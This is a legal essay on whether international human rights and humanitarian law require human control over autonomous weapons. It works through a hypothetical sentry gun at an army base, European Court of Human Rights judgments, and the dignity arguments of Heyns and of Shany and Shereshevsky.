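# Human Rights Law and Human Control of Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict

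## Autonomous weapons, the two bodies of law and the forms of human control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose one guards an army base during a civil war. It has a machine gun on a tower, a thermal camera, and software that classifies what the camera detects. One night, a person appears 800 metres away and walks towards the fence. It could be a rebel with explosives, a shepherd looking for an animal, or a lost soldier. Whether the army may let the gun fire, and whether a soldier must make that decision on the spot, depends largely on which of two bodies of international law governs the shot.

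The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral, independent organisation that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, explains how autonomous weapons work. Sensors measure something such as heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. Software or a simpler mechanism compares the reading with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The person who switched the weapon on therefore does not choose the specific target, and probably will not know who or what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and landmines count as one type. The term does not cover drones that only steer themselves or software that only advises a human commander.

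According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons are now used mostly against objects: incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars, and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and their effects on civilians led states to adopt special treaties. The ICRC is concerned about four trends: the rapid integration of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, growing autonomy in weapons generally, and armies' interest in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations. The last trend includes interest in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike.

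A gun that fires at people on its own would thus depart from usual practice, but it would take little new engineering. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a study of autonomous sentry weapons, describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret whose makers advertised that it could detect a person at 2.2 kilometres by night. The original version could fire without human intervention. After customers raised concerns, the manufacturer required an operator to unlock the gun first. Brehm found that no sentry system then in service attacked without direct human intervention.

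### Two kinds of conflict, two sets of rules on force

The civil war in the example is a non-international armed conflict, which is one between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. An international armed conflict is one between states, and the term includes military occupation. Brehm reports that most scholars think hostilities between states need no particular intensity to count as an international armed conflict, whereas a non-international one requires a certain level of violence between organised parties.

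Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight and whom they must spare. It applies only in armed conflict, to acts connected with that conflict, and it binds both governments and rebels. Its treaty rules are much more extensive for wars between states. Marxsen and Peters contrast the detailed Hague Conventions of 1907, Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I with the sparse treaty law on non-international conflicts, for which Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions supplies some basic rules. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, supplies some of the missing rules. The core rules against attacking civilians and against disproportionate attacks apply in both kinds of conflict.

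Human rights law obliges states to respect and protect individuals, in peace and in war. Under the treaties, a state owes these duties to people within its jurisdiction, meaning those with whom it has a recognised link. That link ordinarily exists for people on the state's own territory, but states and courts disagree about how far it extends abroad.

Each body of law has its own rules on killing. Humanitarian law supplies the conduct-of-hostilities rules, or the rules of combat, while human rights law supplies the law-enforcement rules, familiar to most people as the rules for police. Gaggioli (2013) set out the differences in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, a report on a meeting of 22 practitioners and academics convened by the ICRC.

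| | Conduct-of-hostilities rules | Law-enforcement rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may state forces attack? | Enemy combatants, fighters of an organised armed group, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities | Only a person who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury |
| When? | At any time, unless the person has surrendered, is a captive or is otherwise out of the fight | As a last resort, when nothing less will protect life |
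| Must capture or a warning come first? | Generally not, if the target is lawful | Yes, where possible: arrest, warnings and less harmful means come before lethal force |
| How do bystanders count? | Attackers must take feasible precautions, and the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage | Officers must avoid harming bystanders as far as possible |

Humanitarian law and human rights law use some of the same terms with different meanings, which causes confusion. In combat, "proportionality" compares harm to civilians with military advantage, and the life of a lawful target is not counted. In law enforcement, the officer must weigh the threat the suspect poses against the harm to the suspect and anyone nearby. The meaning of "necessity" also differs. Humanitarian law presumes that attacking an enemy fighter is militarily necessary, while under human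 rights law the state must be able to show that the particular use of force was unavoidable.

If the figure at the fence is a rebel fighter and the combat rules govern, the army may shoot him without calling out. If the law-enforcement rules govern, soldiers must first try to stop him, perhaps with a searchlight and a shouted order, and may shoot to kill only if he threatens someone's life. The shepherd is not a lawful target under either set of rules, but under the combat rules his death may be lawful if he is standing near a fighter whom the army attacks. Law-enforcement rules are less protective in at least one respect. They allow lethal force against anyone when it is absolutely necessary to save life, whereas humanitarian law, as Brehm points out, absolutely forbids direct attacks on certain categories of people.

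Which set of rules applies at the fence is harder to say than the table suggests. Gaggioli's experts discussed a similar case, in which a car in a non-international conflict drives at speed towards an army checkpoint and does not stop when ordered. The organisers asked whether the applicable rules depend on the driver's status or conduct, the location, or how much control the soldiers have, and what the soldiers should do if they are unsure who the driver is. Many participants thought the main test was the status, function or conduct of the person facing force. A thermal camera is worst at establishing these, because a warm outline shows that somebody is there but very little about who it is. Some states do not accept that law-enforcement rules legally apply in war, but their soldiers at checkpoints increasingly follow "escalation of force" procedures, with warnings before shots.

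### Human rights law during war and the 1996 opinion

The ICRC holds that human rights law applies in armed conflict as well as in peacetime, partly for a practical reason. Its legal factsheet *The use of force in law enforcement operations* (2023) notes that officials often have to use force to maintain public order during armed conflicts too. An army in a civil war fights rebels, disperses rioters and arrests thieves, sometimes in the same street.

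The treaties also support this view. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the main global treaty on these rights, and the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors it. The Covenant lets states suspend some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the ban on arbitrary deprivation of life. The European Convention on Human Rights makes an exception for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war, but Gaggioli noted in 2013 that no European state had ever invoked it.

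The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, addressed the meaning of "arbitrary" in its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The Court held that the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life also applies in hostilities, rejecting some states' argument that the Covenant was meant for peacetime and that the law of armed conflict alone covers unlawful killing in hostilities. But it held that whether a particular killing in hostilities is arbitrary depends on the *lex specialis*, in this case the law of armed conflict. Under the *lex specialis* principle, the more specific rule guides or displaces the more general one when both apply.

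Scholars disagree about whether humanitarian law displaces the human rights rules on force in armed conflict or guides their interpretation. According to Gaggioli, some scholars hold that the combat rules are the specific law on the use of force in war, so the law-enforcement rules no longer apply. Brehm works from the second view, that both bodies of law continue to apply and humanitarian law determines the content of the human rights rule where they overlap. On this view, a lawful attack on a fighter does not violate the right to life, but the state keeps its other duties under that right, such as planning operations to limit loss of life and investigating deaths.

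The two readings give the same answer about the killing of an identified rebel during an assault on the base. They give different answers about what happened before and after the shot, including how the army designed its perimeter, what it did to keep shepherds away, and whether anyone investigated the death. Humanitarian law is also not necessarily the more specific law. When Gaggioli's experts discussed detained fighters who riot or try to escape, some argued that the law-enforcement rules were the *lex specialis* because the detainees were already under the state's control.

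A 2006 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, which decides complaints against states that are parties to the European Convention, shows what human rights law can add. Turkish security forces had laid anti-personnel mines around their station, and a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg after following his sheep into the minefield. The Court did not dispute that the mines were there to protect the security forces, and it accepted that the state had not deliberately endangered him. The minefield had a fence and warning signs, and the authorities had informed the villagers. But the Court called these measures clearly insufficient on land where the village grazed its animals, and found a violation of his right to life.

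The judgment is useful here because a mine is the simplest kind of autonomous weapon and the station resembles the base in the example, but it applies only in part. Brehm, who discusses the case at length, notes that the Court did not make clear whether it regarded the mines as part of the conduct of hostilities, in a situation that many others, but not Turkey, recognised as an armed conflict. The Court also identified only a failure to keep people out, and did not say that a soldier should have been watching with the power to stop the explosion.

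### Five forms of human control

Diplomats at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have argued for years over "meaningful human control", a contested phrase for the amount and quality of human involvement that the use of a weapon should require. Some human rights bodies use the phrase too. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. The phrase can cover a decision made during a weapon's design. "Human control at the time of force" is a narrower term that means a person's judgement on a particular use of force while it can still be changed.

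*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the practical measures available for human control. Separating five of them helps the legal argument, because they differ in what they leave a person to decide when the figure appears at the fence.

The army can set limits before it activates the gun. An officer might restrict it to a strip between two fences, to the hours of darkness and to targets of a certain size, and cap the number of rounds. Boulanin and colleagues add control over the surroundings, such as barriers and voice warnings that keep civilians out. Such limits can make the weapon's effects far more predictable. But people make all their judgements beforehand, and nobody makes a decision about the particular person the gun targets.

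When a human must approve each attack at the time of force, the software proposes a target and the weapon does not fire until an operator agrees. Boulanin and colleagues class such a system as remote-controlled rather than autonomous, provided that the operator really deliberates. If the operator approves the software's proposals without deliberating, the system is, in their view, an autonomous weapon in disguise. A legal requirement for human approval of every attack would therefore amount to a ban on autonomous firing wherever it applied.

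Supervision with a veto reverses the default, so the gun fires unless the operator stops it. A person can decide at the time of force, but the attack also goes ahead if the operator is looking at another screen, or needs ten seconds to recognise a shepherd and has only three. Delay in the communication link also matters. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the time between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes.

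Shutdown ends the attack or makes the weapon harmless. When an operator orders it, a human makes a decision at the time of force, although only to stop the weapon and not to put anything in its place. Humanitarian law already contains a duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and shutdown is one way to carry it out. Designers can also build in a mechanism that automatically stops the weapon, destroys it or sends it back to a set area when it malfunctions or strays outside its limits. This may save lives, but the human judgement behind it is made before the launch.

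Remote takeover goes further than shutdown, because an operator assumes direct control of a weapon that has been operating autonomously. The operator can hold fire, keep the camera on the figure and wait to see what he does. After takeover, a human decides every shot. Before it, as under a veto, human intervention depends on somebody noticing in time that there is a reason to step in. Takeover is also technically demanding, because it needs a link that can carry raw sensor data, a display that gives the operator a usable view of the scene, and physical controls for aiming and firing.

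How much of this the law requires depends partly on what counts as one attack. The ICRC holds that each time the weapon selects and strikes a target is an attack, and that this attack begins when a person activates the weapon. Commanders must then judge in advance whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, which the ICRC thinks is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time. Brehm describes a narrower reading from the drafting of Additional Protocol I, when negotiators reportedly took the view that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On that reading, the attack at the base could begin only when the camera picks up the figure, and the legal judgement would have to come after that. Brehm concludes that this would leave little or no room for using autonomous weapons.

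## The argument that each use of force must be judged individually

Several human rights lawyers argue that an army may not decide in advance whether an autonomous gun will kill the next person who approaches a fence. They argue that somebody must consider that particular person and situation before deciding. The argument starts from the law-enforcement rules on force and has four steps.

The argument starts with the test for a lawful killing. Article 2 of the European Convention lets state agents use potentially lethal force only to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. Even then the force must be no more than "absolutely necessary", as the European Court of Human Rights stressed in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In *Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005) the Court explained that this means the force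 must be strictly proportionate. It added that soldiers must in principle let a fugitive escape rather than shoot him if they know he threatens nobody and do not suspect him of a violent offence.

Second, necessity and proportionality depend on facts about one person at one moment, such as whether he is armed, whether he has understood what the soldiers shouted, and whether they could wait another minute. The Court allows for mistakes. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v. Turkey* (2009), it said that force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief that seems valid at the time, for good reasons, but later proves wrong. Brehm reads the cases as requiring a reasonable belief that the particular person targeted poses an imminent threat.

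The third step of the argument concerns programming. Whoever sets the gun's target profile does so before the figure appears. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected in 2016 that with algorithms, the decision to release force is made on the basis of hypotheticals, at a time when no pressing emergency makes such a grave decision unavoidable. The decision therefore applies to a category, such as "human shape inside the outer fence". A Samsung engineer described such a rule in a 2007 magazine article about a robotic sentry for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." Brehm, who quotes both men, points out that North Korean defectors have crossed that zone, as has a South Korean civilian on one occasion.

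The argument's conclusion is that a person must judge each use of force. If the lawfulness of a killing depends on the facts at the time, and the program's response was set earlier, only someone following events can judge whether the killing is lawful.

Brehm adds that replacing a soldier with a sentry gun may remove one of the army's main justifications for shooting. A soldier guarding a fence may shoot to save his own life, but if a machine guards it instead, there may be nobody there whose life needs saving.

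### What the European Court has decided

Supporters of this argument rely on judgments of the Court, none of which concerned a weapon with software that sorts targets. Two dealt with mines and trip-wire devices, and in the others soldiers pulled the trigger. The judgments support the argument's first three steps much better than the fourth.

In *McCann*, soldiers of the Special Air Service, a British special forces regiment, killed three IRA suspects in Gibraltar. The judgment records that they opened fire to prevent the detonation of a car bomb in the town centre. *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995) reports that the Court found a violation by ten votes to nine because the authorities had allowed too little for possible errors in their intelligence while deploying soldiers trained to use lethal force. Since then the Court has repeated that it examines the planning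 and control of an operation as well as the conduct of the person who fired.

Under the reasoning in *McCann*, a court could review the choice of an autonomous gun's target profile and the decision to switch the weapon on. The reasoning also suggests that an army cannot excuse a wrongful killing by saying that no person pulled the trigger. But *McCann* establishes only that bad planning can violate the right to life. The court did not have to decide whether planning could ever be good enough to replace a decision made when force is used.

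The Court came closest to condemning automatic killing in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). East Germany had lined its western border with anti-personnel mines and "automatic-fire systems", and had ordered its guards to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them. After reunification, German courts convicted three former East German leaders of intentional homicide over the deaths of people aged 18 to 28 who had tried to cross. The fugitives were unarmed, threatened nobody, and often had at most a ladder.

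The three men complained in Strasbourg that Germany had punished them retroactively. The Court rejected the complaint. It wrote that the mines and firing devices, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", and the categorical orders to the guards had flagrantly infringed fundamental rights. It also found that the deaths were "in no sense" the result of absolutely necessary force.

This is strong language, but it does not amount to a ruling on automatic weapons as such. The Court was deciding whether the men could have known that they were committing crimes. Brehm notes that it did not assess the devices in isolation and objected to the categorical practice of which they were a part. That practice also served to lock in almost an entire population, an aim the Court refused to accept. An army that protects its base from attack has a better reason to be there. (The devices were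 cruder than their name suggests, too. Brehm describes them as fragmentation mines mounted on the fence and set off by a trip-wire.)

Still, some of the defences that failed in these proceedings could also be made for sentry guns. The former head of the East German border troops argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines lay only in military exclusion zones, behind high fences and warning signs, and that everyone knew of the danger. The Committee considered only retroactive punishment and discrimination. The three leaders made similar arguments before the European Court of Human Rights without success.

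Fences and signs mattered more in the case of Erkan Erol, the boy who lost a leg in a Turkish minefield. *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006), a notice on a Harvard Law School site, reports that he was nine and that the Court's decision was unanimous. Brehm infers from the judgment a general duty to effectively keep out anyone the state may not kill, because a mine reacts to anyone who steps on it and the state therefore knowingly endangers everyone who is likely to walk in. Brehm doubts that many armies could manage this, but accepts that human rights law does not rule out automated killing zones altogether.

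Ten years later, however, the Court found no violation in a similar case. Erkan Sarıhan, aged 12, was herding sheep in a minefield 150 metres from his village when a mine he was playing with exploded and badly injured his face, hands and chest. The minefield had barbed wire and warning signs. *Euro Court finds Turkey rightful in mine zone incident* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that a military inquiry had blamed his parents for not telling him about the minefield. *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (Strasbourg Observers, 2017) called the Court's judgment "astonishingly laconic".

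The judgment is too brief to carry much authority, but the two cases pose a problem for the view that each use of force must be judged individually. If a person had to judge each explosion, no fence could make a minefield lawful, and the Court would have had little reason to examine the fence.

The two shootings in Cyprus support that view much more strongly. On 13 October 1996 Petros Kakoulli, a 58-year-old retired fireman, crossed the ceasefire line into northern Cyprus while gathering snails. A Turkish soldier wounded him with two shots and killed him with another several minutes later. Turkey said that he had ignored warnings, that he had a bayonet and a garrotte in his boots, and that gunmen had killed a sentry in the same area five weeks earlier.

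The Court did not need to decide whether somebody had planted the weapons, because nobody could see them when the soldier fired. The soldier had also told investigators that he shot because he would not otherwise have caught the man. The Court held in *Kakoulli* that unrest in the area did not entitle soldiers to open fire on anyone they found suspicious. They had to be able "to assess all parameters" and to organise their actions to minimise the risk to life.

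Stelios Kalli Panayi, a 19-year-old private in the Cyprus National Guard, had died a few months earlier in the UN buffer zone in Nicosia. His parents said that he was off duty and wanted to swap hats with a soldier from the other side. Turkey said that he was armed and had ignored two warning shots. The Court accepted the UN Secretary-General's report that Kalli Panayi was unarmed and that only one shot was fired.

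In *Kallis and Panayi*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Panayi's uniform could have led the soldiers to suspect a weapon, but held that this could not justify killing him. He was alone and outnumbered, and they could have watched him from a distance until there were clear signs of aggression. An internal report had described the shooting as consistent with existing orders and rules of engagement. A designer might include a feature like a uniform in a target profile, so this judgment probably supports the argument better than any other.

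Even so, the Court judged both shootings by Article 2 and by UN principles written for the police. The same shot at Panayi could have been lawful under the combat rules if it had been fired during active fighting. Both men were also killed by soldiers who were present and able to observe the situation. The Court criticised how those soldiers judged it, but did not have to consider whether a machine might have judged it better.

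### How much control, and whether it extends to combat

In 2017, Brehm turned the argument into a two-level standard. Outside the conduct of hostilities, it requires people to be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every instance of force. If the army at the base were acting under law-enforcement rules, an operator would have to approve each shot or aim the gun directly. Supervision with a veto would seem to fall short, because the gun could fire without the operator doing anything.

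In hostilities, Brehm requires "active and constant" human control over every individual attack, where "constant" can mean continuous or at least frequent and periodic. People must also limit each attack in space and time, so that they can notice when circumstances change and adjust. The required level of control is lower in hostilities because humanitarian law permits killing by category. Brehm accepts that a weapon confined to a small area for a short time could arguably treat anything with the shape and heat signature of an enemy tank as a lawful target. Targeting human shapes this way is harder to justify, since a fighter may be trying to surrender and a civilian may or may not be taking part in the fighting.

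Brehm gives no figure for "frequent". Between checks, the gun could fire at someone no person has looked at. The level of control required in combat is therefore a duty to supervise, and it does not guarantee that a person considers each death.

Either level can apply during a war. Brehm gives the example of an autonomous gun that guards a prisoner-of-war camp and fires at anyone who tries to escape. Humanitarian law itself forbids this. The Third Geneva Convention treats the use of weapons against escaping prisoners as an extreme measure that must always follow a warning, and the ICRC's 1960 commentary adds that guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses an established "death line". Which level applies elsewhere in a war depends on when the combat rules give way to the law-enforcement rules, which is itself disputed.

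Lieblich and Benvenisti, two international lawyers whose work Brehm discusses, go further by holding that the duty applies whichever set of rules governs. They object to "pre-binding", their term for committing to a targeting decision before the circumstances are known. They hold that those who use force owe individuals "due respect", which means considering how a specific act will affect those individuals in the circumstances at the time. Administrative law in many countries has a comparable rule. An official who has discretion must exercise it, and may not adopt a policy so rigid that the facts of an individual case can never change the decision.

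According to Lieblich and Benvenisti, the duty also applies in combat. Humanitarian law requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions. Nobody can determine beforehand what will be feasible or reasonable in a given situation, so attackers must remain able to adjust. They consider it unlawful to leave the final targeting decision to a weapon whose algorithms people cannot alter in real time when circumstances require it.

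The objection has less force when an operator can suspend the gun, narrow its zone or call off a strike, because some possibility of adjustment remains. Another difficulty for the objection is that ordinary weapons also commit their users in advance. A cruise missile may fly for a long time after launch, and few lawyers think it illegal for that reason. Brehm answers that such a weapon is acceptable if the attack is limited tightly enough in space and time and remains under human control.

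That seems right, but it makes the duty a matter of degree. A missile heading for a building that someone has chosen is at one end, and a gun that waits weeks for whoever comes along is near the other. Somewhere between them the commitment becomes too early or too broad, but the principle does not determine where.

Peter Margulies, a legal scholar whom Brehm also cites, makes a milder version of the argument, deriving a duty of "dynamic diligence" from the rules on precautions. Under this duty, people need not authorise each targeting decision, but they must limit how long and how far the weapon operates independently, and must frequently reassess its inputs, its outputs and the way it works with its operators. The level of human control that Brehm calls for in combat is close to this. Other lawyers think commanders can judge enough before launch. None of the cases described above refutes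 that view, because the Court did not apply the combat rules to a programmed weapon in any of them.

### Necessity, proportionality and last resort

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation that helped found the campaign Stop Killer Robots, bases its argument more on what machines can do. Its report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), goes through the law-enforcement test one requirement at a time.

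To decide whether force is necessary, an officer has to recognise a threat, often from tone of voice, facial expression or context. Human Rights Watch notes that companies already sell video software that they say can detect weapons, but argues that detecting an object falls far short of understanding a situation. It also warns that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, a problem that better recognition would not obviously remove. If the shepherd freezes or runs because a gun turret has turned towards him, the software may mistake his fear for hostility and fire.

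In this account, proportionality requires judging how much force a particular threat warrants, in situations that no programmer foresaw. Human Rights Watch adds that people have a natural inhibition against killing. It concedes that machines do not act from fear or anger, but says they lack the compassion that can restrain an officer.

Force must also be a last resort. Under UN principles adopted in 1990, governments should train law enforcement officers in persuasion, negotiation and mediation, so that they need their firearms less often. Human Rights Watch sees little prospect at present of an autonomous weapon that could persuade someone to back down.

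Human Rights Watch makes a more limited claim about armed conflict than Lieblich and Benvenisti do. It accepts that humanitarian law determines which killings in combat are "arbitrary", so it does not ask soldiers to apply the police test to every enemy fighter. It argues that autonomous weapons would have similar trouble with the combat rules. Fighters often wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians means reading their intentions. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage also takes judgement.

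Much of this argument is a forecast about technology, and Human Rights Watch words it cautiously. It says that such systems "might" miss clues and that it "seems unlikely" they will ever read people as well as people do. Most of these points would lose their force if software came to recognise threats more reliably than a frightened conscript. Human Rights Watch anticipates this objection and says that other problems would remain, above all the affront to human dignity, but that is a different argument and has to be assessed separately.

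The UN Human Rights Committee has also been cautious on this point. Its 2019 comment on the right to life, which Human Rights Watch cites, said that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement should not enter service in war or peace unless their use conforms with that right. This would allow a weapon that meets the condition. The Committee's 2020 comment on peaceful assembly makes no such exception and says that fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Heyns and Maina Kiai, another UN rapporteur, had written in 2016 that officers at assemblies must remain personally in control of the actual release of force. That requirement is very close to Brehm's upper level, but it applies only to assemblies.

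### A split-second shot and better sensors

Heyns also described a case that challenges any rule requiring a human to fire every shot. A man is holding hostages and shows himself only for a fraction of a second at a time. A police sniper would be too slow, but a weapon with facial recognition could fire the instant he appears.

Brehm leaves open whether human rights law would allow this, and distinguishes it from other uses because the weapon works within very narrow limits of space and time, under constant and active supervision. People must also have made sure that in these particular circumstances it will hit only the hostage-taker, and not, for example, a brother who looks like him or a hostage he has forced to carry a gun.

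If the shot is lawful, it is because the police have judged this man individually. They know who he is and what he is threatening to do, and they can switch the weapon off if he starts to negotiate. The software determines only the exact moment of the shot. He might still step into view with his hands up, and nobody could then stop the bullet. But a human sniper who fires at a glimpse runs a similar risk, so that risk alone would be an odd reason to forbid the one shot that could save the hostages.

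The case therefore narrows the argument without defeating it. A person must make a decision about the particular target and be able to change it until shortly before the shot, but need not choose the exact moment of firing. The argument still applies to the army at the base, where nobody has made any decision about the figure in the camera.

Better sensors are a more serious challenge. Suppose the army replaces its gun with one that can detect whether a person's hands are empty. It broadcasts a warning in the local languages, turns on a searchlight and waits, and it fires only when someone raises a weapon and aims it at another person. Its rule is still general, but so is the legal rule, which permits force against anyone who poses an imminent threat to life. A sentry also follows standing orders written before the shift began. The gun can also wait longer than the sentry before firing, because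 the sentry could be killed while waiting.

Brehm considers a version of this in which the weapon can reliably tell "lawful targets" from "innocent civilians", and replies that everyone has a right to life, not only the innocent. Belonging to a group, even a well-chosen one such as violent offenders fleeing a high-security prison, does not justify killing someone unless the circumstances at the time do. This is a good argument against any gun that sorts people by shape, place, face or uniform, and the thermal camera at the base can do little more than that. It is a weaker argument against the improved gun, which responds to what a person is doing.

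Some patrol robots carry milder weapons, such as pepper spray. Brehm agrees that such equipment can reduce injuries, but the authorities must still evaluate carefully whether to deploy it and control how it is used.

Lieblich and Benvenisti's broader reply is that a complex world requires constant adjustment. The designers of the improved gun wrote its rule for the situations they could imagine, but the man who raises a rifle may be defending a child from an attacker or holding the weapon out to hand it over. A person facing an unforeseen case can see that the rule does not fit and set it aside. Defenders of the machine can answer that software trained on many examples does not work through a list of foreseen cases and may cope well with new ones. Whether it copes well enough has to be tested, so this part of the argument again depends on how well the machine performs.

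The argument may still rest on the Court's treatment of mistakes. When a soldier shoots a shepherd in error, judges can ask what the soldier saw and whether there were good reasons to believe that the shepherd was about to kill someone. When the gun makes the same error on its own, no person held any belief about the shepherd, and an officer had only a general confidence that the gun seldom makes mistakes. Supporters of individual judgement can argue that relying on this confidence means accepting an error rate, which is a familiar approach to civilian deaths in combat but has no place in a test of absolute necessity.

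Their opponents can point out that a police chief also sends out armed officers knowing that a few of them will shoot the wrong person. But in each of those shootings, an officer will at least have assessed the person before firing. In the Strasbourg judgments, the court assumes that someone made this assessment, but it does not say whether the law would require one if a machine made fewer mistakes.

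## The argument from dignity and the freedom not to kill

Some lawyers hold that a human must make the decision to kill even if the gun at the army base makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced and fires only at people whom the combat rules allow the army to kill. They argue that being killed by a machine violates even a lawful target's dignity. Rosert and Sauer explain in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that opponents of these weapons need an argument of this kind because the objection that the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants no longer applies once they can.

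### Heyns and the right to a dignified life

Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, made the best-known version of the argument. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns 2017) asks two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines can follow the targeting rules at least as well as people, and Heyns expects that they will in a growing number of situations. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines should have the power of life and death at all, and he argues that they should not, however well they perform.

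Heyns starts from the point that people who lose their protection against attack keep their other rights. The army may kill a rebel fighter, but the fighter still has a right to dignity. Heyns also reads the right to life as protecting a dignified life, not just biological survival. Dignity requires others to treat each person as an irreplaceable individual and never as a mere object. A weapon that matches a heat signature to a target profile cannot do that. Its targets, Heyns writes, have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". According to the ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some states have taken up the dignity objection in the Geneva talks.

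With the words "futile or not", Heyns concedes that in modern war the target often has no real chance to appeal to anyone. In his view, autonomous weapons would remove the hope of such an appeal, and that loss would affect everyone who knows they might one day be killed by one.

Heyns also makes a more practical argument. At present, a killing in war must be legal, and some human must also think it warranted. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged American bomber to safety, though shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Heyns argues that if armies set autonomous weapons to use all the force the law allows, people whom such restraint would have saved will die.

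Heyns asks for less human control than all this might suggest. He requires somebody to deliberate at some point in the process leading to an attack, though not necessarily before every shot. He can even imagine accepting a weapon that humans only program and can override, provided they have time to use the override. At the base, he might therefore accept a supervisor who can veto an attack. But if the operator is watching a dozen screens, the man at the fence has little more chance of appealing to a human than if the gun were unsupervised.

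### Two general comments and their legal force

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights monitors the African Charter, which, unlike the European Convention, contains an explicit right to dignity. In paragraph 35 of its 2015 General Comment 3 on the right to life, the Commission said that states should consider using new weapons technologies in hostilities only if they strengthen the protection of the right to life of those affected. It also required meaningful human control over the selection of human targets and the use of force. A weapon that saved civilians might meet the first condition but not the second.

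The UN Human Rights Committee was more guarded in paragraph 65 of its General Comment 36, published in 2019. It wrote that states which use, trade in or develop weapons "must always consider" the effect on the right to life. It said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", for example, raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that they should not be put into service unless "it has been established" that their use conforms with international law.

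Paragraph 65 therefore puts the burden of proof on the state, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or prescribe any form of human control. The Committee did not say what would count as proof, or whether any machine could have the compassion and judgement it mentioned.

Both documents are general comments rather than treaties. A general comment is a monitoring body's guidance on what a treaty means, and lawyers usually class it as "soft law". The ban on arbitrary killing binds the states that joined the Covenant or the Charter. The monitoring body's reading of that ban can influence courts and governments, but a state does not break the law merely by disagreeing with it.

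The two comments also give Heyns's view little independent support, because he helped draft the African one and was a member of the UN Committee when it adopted the other.

### Permission to kill and the choice to refrain

Yuval Shany, another member of the Committee at that time, has since developed a different version of the argument with his fellow law professor Yahli Shereshevsky. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they assume that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers and better at obeying the law. They want to protect the ability to choose, and they avoid basing their case on compassion because soldiers can also be angry and cruel.

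Shany and Shereshevsky's main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, although the laws of war would have allowed it. For Shany and Shereshevsky, his reasons matter less than his freedom to refuse, whether from pity, from principle or on a whim. They see that freedom as part of a soldier's dignity as someone who makes choices. It also matters to the enemy soldier, who can believe until the last moment that he might be spared.

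Shany and Shereshevsky also argue from the structure of humanitarian law, which permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. If a rebel fighter comes down to wash in a stream outside the fence, the army may shoot him or let him finish. They see this discretion as central to a body of law that treats violence as a regrettable compromise. A machine that fires whenever the law allows turns the permission into something close to an instruction. It could follow every individual rule and still bring about "the full extent of permissible force, all the time, against all legitimate targets".

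Whether that would happen depends on how armies use the weapons. Commanders hold the permission too, and an officer who leaves the gun switched off, or limits it to armed people within fifty metres, has chosen not to use part of it. But this kind of restraint works by category, and an officer is unlikely to write an exception for men holding up their trousers. The structural point is persuasive as a warning about what tireless weapons make likely, but less so as proof that the law already requires a human to decide.

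### The legal step from silence to a duty

To turn the moral argument into a legal one, Shany and Shereshevsky first look to humanitarian law, where they find no explicit rule requiring human control. A lawyer could try to derive one from the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". They warn that states might reject the new duty, as they largely rejected the ICRC's 2009 guidance that soldiers should use no more force than necessary even against lawful targets. They also warn that deriving new duties from the principle of humanity could open the way for military lawyers to derive new permissions from military necessity.

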